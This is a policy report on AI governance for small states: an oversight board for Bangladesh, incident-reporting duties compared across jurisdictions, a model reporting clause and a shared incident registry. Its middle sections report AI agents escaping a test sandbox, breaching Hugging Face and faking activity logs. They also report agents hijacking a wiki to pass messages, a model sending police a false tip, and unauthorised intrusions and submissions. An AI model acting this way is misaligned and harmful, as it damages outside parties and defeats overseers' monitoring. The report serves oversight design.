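A public board needs a statute, because without one a company can ignore its requests and a minister can abolish it by letter. According to *Bangladesh’s AI Moment* (Wasif, 2026), the oversight committee in Bangladesh's draft AI policy depends on an Act of Parliament that nobody had drafted by January 2026. A later law can still weaken a board set up by statute. Human Rights Watch warns in *The National Human Rights Commission Bill 2026* (2026) that a new bill would reduce Bangladesh's human rights commission to a body that mainly resolves complaints.

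A board can be called "quasi-judicial", meaning that it decides cases somewhat like a court, without being independent. Another Bangladeshi council with that label oversees state surveillance. According to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Digital Policy Reforms in Bangladesh*, the home secretary chairs it, and its members are senior officials from the law ministry and the Armed Forces Division. An AI board made up this way would struggle to suspend a system used by the police or a welfare agency. It is safer for several institutions to nominate one or two members each, with terms that end in different years. It is also safer for a court to decide whether there are grounds to remove a member.

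The board needs at least one lawyer and someone who can analyse the data. It also needs people from the groups that AI systems affect. They may know, for example, that many northern applicants are self-employed because the region has few salaried jobs. One such member among four professionals is easy to outvote or ignore, so two are better. The board should pay these members the same fee as the experts, since otherwise only people with a salary or savings could afford to serve.

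### Evidence, deadlines and publication

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators need two kinds of record. Technical records show how people used the system, what it did and how its permissions changed. Organisational records show which safeguards the company had documented, what it changed after launch and who approved the changes. With only the technical records, the board might learn that version 4.3 penalised self-employed applicants, but not that a manager had seen the test result and released the version anyway.

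These records can disappear quickly, so the board should be able to order a company to preserve them on the day the board hears of an incident, before deciding whether to investigate. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers store complete activity logs for an initial period and keep them longer if an investigation needs them. Incident reports could contain redacted logs, with fuller ones available to investigators.

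Annex 13 has deadlines that an AI board could copy. For accidents that attract heightened public attention, investigators should publish established facts within 30 days. They should publish the final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The other countries involved normally get 30 days to comment on the draft, and investigators append any comments they reject, as IFALPA explains. The same arrangement would let a supplier put its objections on record but not block the report.

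### Which decisions should bind

The board's approval decisions must be binding, or a company could disregard them, as Axon did. Both the company and the people affected should be able to appeal to a court, and the decision should stay in force during an appeal unless the court suspends it.

Investigators' recommendations are usually not binding, even in aviation. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) told Congress that a proposed law would not implement many of the recommendations, including one to require a collision-warning technology. According to a later NTSB statement, legislators met with the board and published a revised text in March that would require the agencies concerned to act. A respected board can therefore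 influence the law without the power to give orders, but this takes time and depends on legislators' willingness to listen.

Binding recommendations would also make investigators more like prosecutors, which would give witnesses more reason to stay silent. A workable compromise is to require every company or agency that receives a recommendation to publish, within 60 days, what it will do or why it refuses. If the lender's system is still causing harm, the regulator should use its own powers to stop it immediately rather than wait for the final report.

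### A national board or a regional one

According to Hasan's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*, the Bangladeshi committee would audit AI systems for bias and recommend suspending those that violate ethical standards or human rights. It would therefore both collect and judge the evidence, but somebody else would have to order the suspension. The plan may still change, as a new government was still preparing its AI policy in July 2026 (The Financial Express, *Bangladesh drafting human-centric AI policy*, 2026).

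Bangladesh could share a board with its neighbours instead. Seven West African states have tried this for air accidents through a joint investigation agency, BAGAIA. When its commissioner took office in 2019, only Nigeria and Cape Verde had working authorities of their own. By 2025, five of the seven had established them (Omoh, *Accident Investigation, regional aviation safety cooperation*). This is the commissioner's own account of his term, and the agency may not deserve all the credit. He also warned that irregular funding and limited participation by member states put the gains at risk (Omoh, *BAGAIA Seeks Greater Support, Funding from BAG States*). The work remained very uneven, with BAGAIA (2024) listing 154 safety recommendations from Nigeria, seven from Cape Verde and none from the other five.

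A regional body is better suited to investigating rare events, because people forget skills they seldom use. The airline association IATA suggests that many states have lost the capacity to investigate because accidents have become so rare. Only 63 percent of reports on accidents between 2019 and 2023 were completed in line with states' commitments. Engineering News' *Africa's air safety record improved last year* gives a completion rate of 19 percent for sub-Saharan Africa and 78 percent for North America. ENCASIA, the network of European investigators, notes in a presentation that regional bodies can share costs and experience but may coordinate less smoothly with local authorities just after an accident.

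Each country should handle approvals itself, because they are frequent and depend on national law, local languages and knowledge of who might be harmed. Serious AI incidents that need a full investigation will probably be rarer, and investigators can use many of the same skills in any country. Bangladesh could therefore keep a small national approval board and agree with other states on a shared list of investigators, without setting up a new organisation. Annex 13, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, already lets a state delegate an investigation to another state or a regional body. In March 2026 ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, adopted an amendment with guidance that suggests delegating where a conflict of interest could undermine trust in the findings. The amendment applies from November 2028.

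### The case for independent investigation, and the objections

Under the EU's AI Act, companies investigate their own serious incidents, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for providers of AI systems to report the result. Public databases can't fill the gap because, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) observes, they rely mainly on media reports and have no investigators. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It argues that voluntary inquiries, such as the one after OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face, produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* had already proposed a dedicated agency.

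Advocates of these investigations often point to aviation, where the accident rate fell from one per 268,703 flights in 2005 to one per 760,000 in 2025, according to IATA. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the investigations. In AI, investigations are likely to help most when many companies use the same product, because one report can then lead to repairs at all of them.

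Cost is a fair objection. Suppose a board reviews 24 systems a year, with three members spending two days on each at US$300 a day. The reviews would cost US$43,200 and a secretary another US$30,000. Two investigations, each taking 30 days of members' time and 20 days of an outside investigator's at US$750 a day, would add US$48,000. All these figures are assumptions. The total of US$121,200 is about a fifth of the regulator's US$600,000 audit budget, or the price of more than two full audits. A country that can't afford both should fund the audits first, because the board needs evidence to make sound decisions.

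Companies may object to losing secrecy. Annex 13 restricts the use of some investigation records for other purposes, and an AI board can likewise protect witness statements and trade secrets while publishing its findings. The regulator must keep its own right to obtain the original logs, or a company could hide evidence by handing it to the investigators. The regulator can also offer companies something in return for openness. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a proposal for Utah's AI office under which companies in the state's supervised testing programme would pledge to publish the findings of investigations.

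Delays in review can harm the people a board is meant to protect. According to DigiBangla Tech's *Experts Call for Inclusive AI Policy to Safeguard Women and Children*, Calvin Duff, a British specialist in AI governance, warned that classifying medical AI too broadly as high-risk could hold up services in rural Bangladesh, where doctors are scarce. A board can reduce the delay by reviewing only the systems near the top of the regulator's list and allowing small supervised trials in the meantime. For instance, a hospital could test a new alarm on one ward while nurses continue their normal checks.

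The hardest problem in a small country is that the few available experts may be biased toward the company under investigation. For example, the only two people who understand credit scoring may both have worked for the lender. A foreign specialist can then replace them, as with auditors, by video if necessary. ICAO's new guidance also suggests inviting outside observers, who would at least make a biased investigation harder to hide.

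### A minimum charter for a five-member board

This charter separates approval from investigation within one small board. The separation is imperfect because the members are still colleagues, so an outsider leads each investigation.

1. **Basis and money.** A statute creates the board, and a levy on deployers funds it under a budget fixed for three years.
2. **Members.** The board has a lawyer as chair, two members who can analyse AI systems and their data, and two from affected groups. They serve single four-year terms with staggered end dates.
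3. **Appointment and removal.** The courts nominate the lawyer, universities the analysts, and consumer and community groups the other two. Parliament confirms them. Only a court can remove a member, for misconduct, incapacity or a hidden conflict of interest.
4. **Conflicts.** Members publish their ties to companies and agencies over the past four years. A member with a relevant tie may answer questions but leaves before the discussion and vote, and a substitute takes the seat.
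5. **Approval.** The chair, one analyst and one affected-group member decide each application by majority, after staff have checked at least three of its claims against original records.
6. **Investigation.** The two members who did not take part in the approval investigate any later incident, under a lead investigator from outside the country.
7. **Evidence.** The board can demand documents, logs and interviews, and order a company to preserve its records immediately.
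8. **Deadlines.** The board decides applications within 30 days of receiving a complete file. Investigators publish the established facts within 30 days and a final report within 12 months, or explain the delay.
9. **Publication.** The board publishes its decisions, reasons, dissents and reports. It decides what to redact and states how much it removed.
10. **Effect.** Approvals, refusals and conditions bind. Recommendations from investigations require a public answer within 60 days.
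11. **Appeal.** The company or anyone affected can appeal an approval decision to a court within 30 days. Investigation reports carry written objections instead.
12. **Testing the board.** The state's audit office submits one fictitious application a year and publishes the result.

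## Writing a duty to report incidents

Investigators can order a company to preserve its records only once they know something has gone wrong. Companies seldom volunteer news that could lead to a fine or a lawsuit, so the law has to require them to report it. Many of the reporting duties governments have written so far would be easy to avoid because part of the rule is missing.

### Four elements

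Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what triggers the duty, how soon the report is due, and what the consequence is for not reporting.

A law should name one address for incident reports that an official reads every day. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a case in which an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the case.

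The reporting period needs a defined start as well as a length. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A three-day deadline starting at detection would not have shortened the two months during which the incident went undetected.

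Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of incident reporting in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which exclude the United States and China. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report. Only three state both a period for reporting and a consequence: two in EU law, and a Brazilian resolution that applies to courts. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, and the other eight (Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates) have no duty at all.

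Schwab and colleagues consider a duty unenforceable in practice if any of the four elements is missing. That is a little too strict. A regulator could probably show that a six-month wait breaks a rule to report "without undue delay", but it would have to argue about every shorter wait, and a small office can't handle many such disputes.

### The rules compared

The EU changed its rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. In the table, a provider is the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market.

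| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Period | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the AI Office | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | Fine | In force, but with little to apply to yet |
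| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to US$1 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Almost the same as California's | 72 hours | Up to US$1 million, then US$3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers, to the state | Almost the same as California's | 72 hours | Up to US$1 million, then US$3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
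| India, cyber-incident guidelines | Organisations, to the national cyber agency, CERT-In | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks | 6 hours | None stated | Guidance that builds on an existing duty |
| Brazil, resolution for the judiciary | Courts, to another public body | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Corrective measures | In force |
| South Korea, financial-sector guidelines | Financial companies, to their supervisor | AI incident that may grow into a systemic risk | "Immediately" | None | Voluntary |

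Article 73 would matter most to the lender's applicants because the AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. But the Omnibus postponed the requirements for that group of systems until 2 December 2027. Small companies will also have to report incidents once the requirements apply, because the Act lets them simplify their quality management but doesn't exempt them from reporting (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026).

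The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. Under the new Article 75(1a), a company that built both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it generally reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the relevant national authority (Council of the EU (2026)). The deadlines are the same as under Article 73.

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the three American laws are very similar. None of them would cover the lender. If a country that hosts no frontier developer copied one of these laws, almost nobody there would have to report incidents under it.

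### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In mid-2026, OpenAI tested internally how well its models could hack, with the usual safety filters switched off. The models worked in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and searched for the test answers. Their search led them to Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

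The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026). Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

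In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw models reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) takes these dates from the company's technical report, in which OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

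If the law had required OpenAI to report the escape within 72 hours of the June alert, the report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have been due on 12 July, after the attack had begun. Even the earlier report might have changed nothing, because an official would have had to read it, understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop the test.

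### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", which include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and catastrophic harm, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or US$1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no such harm. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a state homeland security official, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" (CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026)).

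SB 53 has one reporting trigger that does not depend on injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to draw out such behaviour. Mission Local reported that an investigation by METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could have argued that the trigger applied because OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, but California's officials did not take that view.

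OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. It wants developers to report conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Because of the word "could", the proposal would cover some near misses. But it would not cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which involved no confidential information.

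### How the EU handled it

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. They dispute two points.

One open question is whether the AI Act's reporting duty covers a model under test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the duty, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market and Article 55 concerns models already on sale. The main model involved was an unreleased prototype, but the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe.

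The other question is whether the harm was serious enough. The breach killed nobody, and it is debatable whether stolen code and credentials amount to serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta note that the guidance isn't binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

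The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI had disclosed were insufficient. It sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). That is more than California could do under SB 53. The Office could ask follow-up questions of a company that will want to keep selling in Europe, which gives it leverage that few small regulators have.

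The EU's results in other cases were less clear. In May, OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv, in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, that the company filed no formal report. Agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv states that OpenAI did not report this either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes the Commission confirming that it did. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether there was undue delay.

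OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which is more precise than Article 55. The code gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki takeover fits neither category well because nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm.

### What the other rules would have required

Article 73 would not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because a hacking test is not a high-risk system on the market. The New York and Illinois laws would probably have made no difference even if they had been in force. They shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but their definition is nearly the same as California's, and Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it.

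India's six-hour rule covers cyber incidents, so it would probably have applied to the breach if Hugging Face had been subject to it. But Hugging Face would most likely have filed the report, and at first it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Brazil's resolution would have applied only if a court had been using the system. South Korea's guidelines ask financial companies to report AI incidents that may become systemic, so they could have covered a similar attack on a bank, although the bank could have ignored them without penalty.

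In every case, whether OpenAI would have had to report depended on the trigger, meaning the definition of which incidents must be reported. Neither the shortest deadline in this group, six hours, nor the largest American penalty, US$3 million, would have led OpenAI to report. A small regulator should therefore spend most of its drafting time on the trigger.

### Near misses

None of the instruments that Schwab and colleagues mapped imposes a binding duty to report a near miss. The EU's code of practice defines the term but lets the developer decide whether a near miss is important enough to report. South Korea's guidelines call for a report as soon as there is concern that an incident may occur. This rule is better, but it is voluntary. In the United States, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026 that defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable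 or imminent risk of a control incident. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses.

The argument for including near misses is that harm often depends on luck. OpenAI's models reached the internet in May and did not attack Hugging Face until July, although the weakness was the same. The difficulty is the number of reports. If 200 systems each had five near misses a year and each report took an official an hour (all assumed figures), the 1,000 reports would take 125 working days, more than half of one official's year.

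A regulator can cut that burden by also asking, for each near miss, whether another user could have the same fault. A faulty update may be about to reach other lenders, which need a warning within days. If the fault came from a spreadsheet that only one lender uses, a line in a quarterly list is enough. If one near miss in ten is urgent and each line in the lists takes two minutes, the same 1,000 events would take about 16 days.

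### Incidents during testing

Companies have good reasons to want tests left out of a duty to report incidents. A hacking test is supposed to show a model hacking, and a developer that had to report every such result might run fewer tests or keep fewer logs. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a test, and that made it no less harmful to the people there.

The number of incidents that companies find also depends on whether they look for them. An Anthropic manager told the California hearing that the company reviewed 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents nobody there had noticed, in which models had entered the systems of real organisations.

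A workable rule would require developers to report any incident in which a model, without permission, affects a person, computer system or data outside a test, whether or not the model is on sale. Developers could keep misbehavior inside a sandbox to themselves. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach and a case Hoefer describes, in which a model meant to fill in practice forms submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real US State Department website.

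The boundary also matters for trials inside the country. If a hospital tries out a new alarm on real patients, the trial should not count as sandbox testing, and the hospital should report a missed emergency just as it would for a finished product.

### When the developer is abroad

Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has a binding duty in force for developers to report serious AI incidents. Existing duties fall on deployers, public bodies or supervised companies. Placing the duty there is mostly the right choice for a regulator with little leverage abroad, since a deployer such as a lender is within reach and knows what happened to its applicants.

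For some systems, the duty to report has to extend beyond the developer. The developer of an open-weight model can't observe what goes wrong when users run it on their own computers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore recommends that reporting duties cover the whole supply chain.

A deployer can't see inside the supplier's system, so it may know that approvals in the north fell in April without knowing that version 4.3 caused the fall. Its contract should oblige the supplier to tell it about incidents elsewhere that involve the same version. Even with the supplier's statement, the deployer still has to document what the incident meant for its own system. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, makes this argument about the AI Act.

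A duty on deployers alone would have produced no report of the Medicare breach, because the Australian government was a victim of OpenAI's agent and not an OpenAI customer. The law should therefore also bind foreign developers that harm people or systems in the country. A small state may never collect a fine under that rule, but a company that wants to behave well will know whom to tell and by when.

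### New channels or borrowed ones

The EU built new reporting channels for AI, while India, Israel and South Korea mostly use channels that already existed for cyber incidents, financial crime or breaches of personal data. Reusing existing channels suits a regulator with few staff, because companies already know how to use them and the authority receiving the reports already has powers over those companies.

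An existing duty to report incidents may not cover the harm an AI system causes. The lender probably already reports computer outages and data leaks to the central bank. A system that wrongly refuses loans to self-employed northerners causes neither, so the lender could choose not to report it without breaking any rule.

Israel has found an inexpensive way around this. Its anti-money-laundering authority told companies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion, and it can retrieve those reports separately. The central bank could do something similar for the lender by adding unfair or unexplained refusals to its list of reportable events and a box marked "AI involved" to its form. It would then forward a copy of each report to the AI regulator. A new channel is worth building only for sectors that have none, such as hiring.

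### Penalties and protection

India's AI governance guidelines describe a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of a penalty. A separate Indian report on AI in finance recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach". The EU fines companies that fail to report. According to Schwab and colleagues, India is the only jurisdiction in their sample that deliberately left out a penalty.

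Either approach fails if used alone. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what broke, who knew about it and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. A company that expects to be fined for reporting honestly will be tempted to keep quiet. But if there is no penalty for failing to report, a company that would rather not report has little to fear.

An example with assumed figures shows how the two work together. The lender discovers that its system discriminates. The fine for discrimination is US$100,000, bad publicity would cost another US$20,000, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone else will expose the fault if the lender says nothing.

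| | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, no fine for silence | US$120,000 | US$24,000 |
| Protection from the discrimination fine | US$20,000 | US$24,000 |
| Protection and a US$200,000 fine for silence | US$20,000 | US$64,000 |

Without protection, the fine for not reporting would have to exceed US$480,000 before reporting became cheaper than silence. With protection, reporting is slightly cheaper even without a fine. But it is no longer cheaper if the chance of exposure falls to 10 percent, because silence then costs only US$12,000 on average. Adding the US$200,000 fine brings that average back up to US$32,000.

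A company that can avoid a fine by reporting a fault has less reason to prevent it. Protection from fines should therefore cover only faults that the company did not cause deliberately or recklessly, reports on time, and then repairs. It should not stop victims from claiming compensation or the regulator from switching off a dangerous system. GovAI recommends testing such protections, called safe harbours, in pilots first. This is sensible, since nobody has yet shown how much more openly AI companies report when they have them.

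### Reports from workers and affected people

A company may not notice an incident, or may notice it and not report it. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the takeover of the German wiki and the activity at RubyGems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper that draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, describes users, victims and anyone else who knows about an incident as possible reporters, alongside companies.

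Workers are often the first to know about an incident. California protects frontier developers' employees who report certain dangers, and an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel (O'Melveny). Illinois adopted California's whistleblower protections, but New York's RAISE Act has none.

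Anonymity is weaker in a small country. If the lender employs three data analysts, its managers can guess who reported a statistical fault, so the law should also forbid retaliation. It can require the employer to prove that any dismissal in the year after the report had another cause. An anonymous reporter should receive a case number and a way to answer questions, since the regulator may not be able to check the report otherwise.

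Affected people need to know that software was involved. A loan refusal should say so and give a telephone number or web address for complaints. The regulator should test the number, because most test calls about hiring tools in New York City never reached the right department. California's portal accepts reports from the public as well as from developers, and the EU lets people complain to the authorities about breaches of the AI Act.

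### A model clause

The following text covers the four elements and the choices above. A country would have to fit it to its own law, fill in the amount of the fine, and add definitions.

1. **Who reports.** A deployer must report to the regulator through the address that the regulator publishes. A developer must do the same when it learns of an event in this country or affecting a person or system here, and must warn every deployer here that uses the affected version.
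2. **What they report.** The duty covers (a) a serious incident; (b) smaller harms with a common cause that together would be a serious incident; (c) any unauthorised effect of a test on people, data or systems outside it; and (d) a near miss.
3. **When.** The report is due within 72 hours after anyone working for the company has reasonable grounds to suspect the event, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. A fuller report follows within 15 days. Near misses go into a quarterly list unless another user may have the same fault.
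4. **Content and records.** The report names the system and version, what happened, who may be affected and what the company has done. The company preserves all related records.
5. **Silence.** A company that reports late, falsely or not at all pays a fine of up to [amount]. If a public body does so, the regulator publishes the failure and orders a correction.
6. **Candour.** A company pays no fine for a fault that it reports on time and repairs, unless it acted deliberately or recklessly. This does not limit victims' claims or the regulator's power to stop a system.
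7. **Other reporters.** Anyone may report, anonymously if they wish. Nobody may punish a person for reporting in good faith.

Paragraph 2(b) closes a gap that Schwab and colleagues note in both the EU's and California's rules, which don't provide a way to count related incidents together when each is below the threshold. For example, 2,000 wrongly refused loans with the same cause add up to a substantial harm, even though each refusal is a small one. For the report form, a regulator can adapt the template that the Commission published in November 2025 for incidents involving the most powerful models.

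On 2 March an analyst finds that the lender approves self-employed northern applicants at 0.44 times the rate of similar applicants elsewhere. Together the refusals fall under paragraph 2(b), although no single one would count as a serious incident. The first report is due on 5 March and the fuller one on 17 March. If the lender meets both dates and repairs the system, it pays no fine for the discrimination, although the applicants can still claim compensation. If the analyst's manager decides to wait for the next update instead, the lender faces a fine for failing to report, and the analyst can report directly to the regulator.

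On 9 May a hospital's alarm system stops working for six hours after a restart. A nurse on a routine round notices that a patient is getting worse, and the patient recovers. A near miss like this would normally go on the quarterly list, but four other hospitals use the same version of the system, so the report is due on 12 May. The supplier must warn the other four hospitals as soon as it learns of the fault.

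A foreign company is testing an agent when the agent breaks into the state's pension website and copies unpublished statistics. The company's staff see this in a log on 1 June. Paragraph 2(c) applies even though the company has no customers in the country, and the report is due on 4 June. The company emails the pension agency's general inbox on 1 July, 27 days late and to the wrong address. It owes a fine that the regulator probably can't collect. The state's best remaining options are to publish the failure and consider it when its ministries next buy AI services.

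## Running an incident registry shared between countries

When a regulator in a small country receives its first report of a particular fault in a hospital alarm, it may not be able to tell whether the software is defective or somebody at the hospital restarted it incorrectly. A few more reports of the same fault would remove most of the doubt, but they could take years to come in.

Suppose the fault occurs ten times a year in each of ten countries, and hospitals report 6 percent of the cases. Each regulator then receives an average of 0.6 reports a year, or one every 20 months. If the reports arrive independently, the chance that a regulator gets at least three in one year is about 2 percent. The ten regulators together receive an average of six a year, and their chance of getting at least three is about 94 percent.

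They gain this advantage only if somebody compares the reports. None of the laws that Schwab and colleagues mapped in twenty jurisdictions assigns this task to any body, even within one country. States that want a shared registry therefore have to assign it themselves.

### The precedent in medicines

In 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia independently linked thalidomide, a sedative, to severe birth defects. Companies had been selling it since 1957, and it had harmed thousands of children in dozens of countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) responded in 1968 by starting a programme in which ten countries pooled reports of suspected side effects. More than 150 countries now belong. To become a full member, a country must name a national centre and show that it can send reports in the common format. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, an independent foundation in Sweden, runs the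 programme's database, VigiBase, which held more than 40 million reports by 2025.

Nobody can find patterns in 40 million reports by reading them. The centre's software compares the number of reports that link a drug to a reaction with the number to expect if the two were unrelated:

expected = reports on the drug × reports of the reaction ÷ all reports

The same calculation works for AI. Assume that a registry holds 2,000 reports, of which 40 concern the hospital alarm and 50 describe some system that stopped working after a restart. The expected number of reports with both features is 40 × 50 ÷ 2,000, or one. If the registry has eight, something probably connects the alarm with restarts. VigiBase expresses the difference as an "information component":

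log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))

For the alarm, the score is log₂(8.5 ÷ 1.5), or about 2.5. A score of zero means the reports match expectations, and each additional point means the adjusted ratio doubles. Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected numbers keeps very small numbers from inflating the ratio. Two reports where 0.1 were expected give a raw ratio of 20, but an adjusted ratio of only about 4.

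Specialists then read the reports behind a high score, because a score can be high for reasons other than harm from the drug. For example, a newspaper article about a drug may prompt many patients to report the same reaction. The score is also a poor measure of how dangerous a drug is, since VigiBase does not record how many people took it without a reaction. An AI registry could do better if regulators ask deployers how many people each system affects, because they can then divide the number of reports by that figure.

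Hazell and Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported, which is the source of the 6 percent in the example above. In studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85 percent. AI incidents may go unreported even more often because, unlike a patient who took a pill, a rejected loan applicant may not know that software was involved.

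Poor countries contribute very few reports to VigiBase. According to Ampadu and colleagues (2016), 35 African members had supplied 0.88 percent of its reports by September 2015, when Africa had about 16 percent of the world's population. The share may have grown since. If an AI registry had the same imbalance, a chatbot that gave dangerous answers only in Hausa would produce a handful of reports among thousands from elsewhere, and analysts could easily overlook them.

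So membership alone does not give a small state much protection against faults that mainly affect its own people. The state also has to send reports, which takes staff and software. The Uppsala centre offers members a ready-made system for collecting and managing reports, and an AI registry should do the same. Even for New York State, which is much richer than most of these countries, Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that lowers the cost of reporting.

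### One report from start to finish

The following example is invented, but it shows the steps a shared registry needs. A hospital's alarm stopped working on 9 May, and the regulator had the report by 12 May.

The regulator copies the report into the registry on 13 May, in the original language and in translation. At *intake*, a clerk checks that the report includes a product, an event, a date and a contact, and gives it a number. A report with gaps still goes in, marked as incomplete, because the missing details may arrive later.

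The clerk then *identifies the system*. The hospital knows the alarm by a local reseller's brand name, but the registry's product list shows that it is version 2.6 of software sold under two other names in neighbouring countries. Without such a list, three reports about the same software could look like reports about three products. VigiBase relies on a similar dictionary, which links brand names to active ingredients. The list should also include any general-purpose model inside a product, since a fault in one model could affect both a bank's chatbot and a clinic's translation tool. For systems hosted abroad, the clerk also records the exact time of the event, because the supplier may change the software without changing its name.

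The registry can grade severity on the five levels that Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out for the OECD in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. If a patient recovers after a failure that could have killed someone, the clerk records a serious hazard. The record should show what happened separately from what could have happened. If the clerk graded only the outcome, this case would rank below one in which a chatbot was rude to a customer.

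By 14 May the supplier has filed its own report and the nurse has sent one anonymously. The registry *links these duplicates* under one number but keeps all three reports, because the nurse mentions that the alarm's screen showed a green light the whole time, which the hospital left out. Merging too much can do more damage than merging too little. If software combined failures in two countries because their descriptions were similar, the registry would show one incident instead of a pattern. A person should confirm any merge where the dates or places differ.

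The registry also has to protect personal and trade data. The patient's name never leaves the hospital. But in a small country, "a 71-year-old man in the island's only cardiac ward" identifies him almost as well, so the shared record gives an age band and a type of hospital instead. The supplier's configuration files stay with the national regulator, and the registry records only that they exist and whom to ask about them.

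During *analysis*, someone finds two earlier reports from neighbouring countries. One hospital had blamed a power cut in February, and another had blamed an electrician in April. All three sites had restarted version 2.6 during the night. This doesn't establish the cause, but it makes it much less likely that the three incidents are unrelated.

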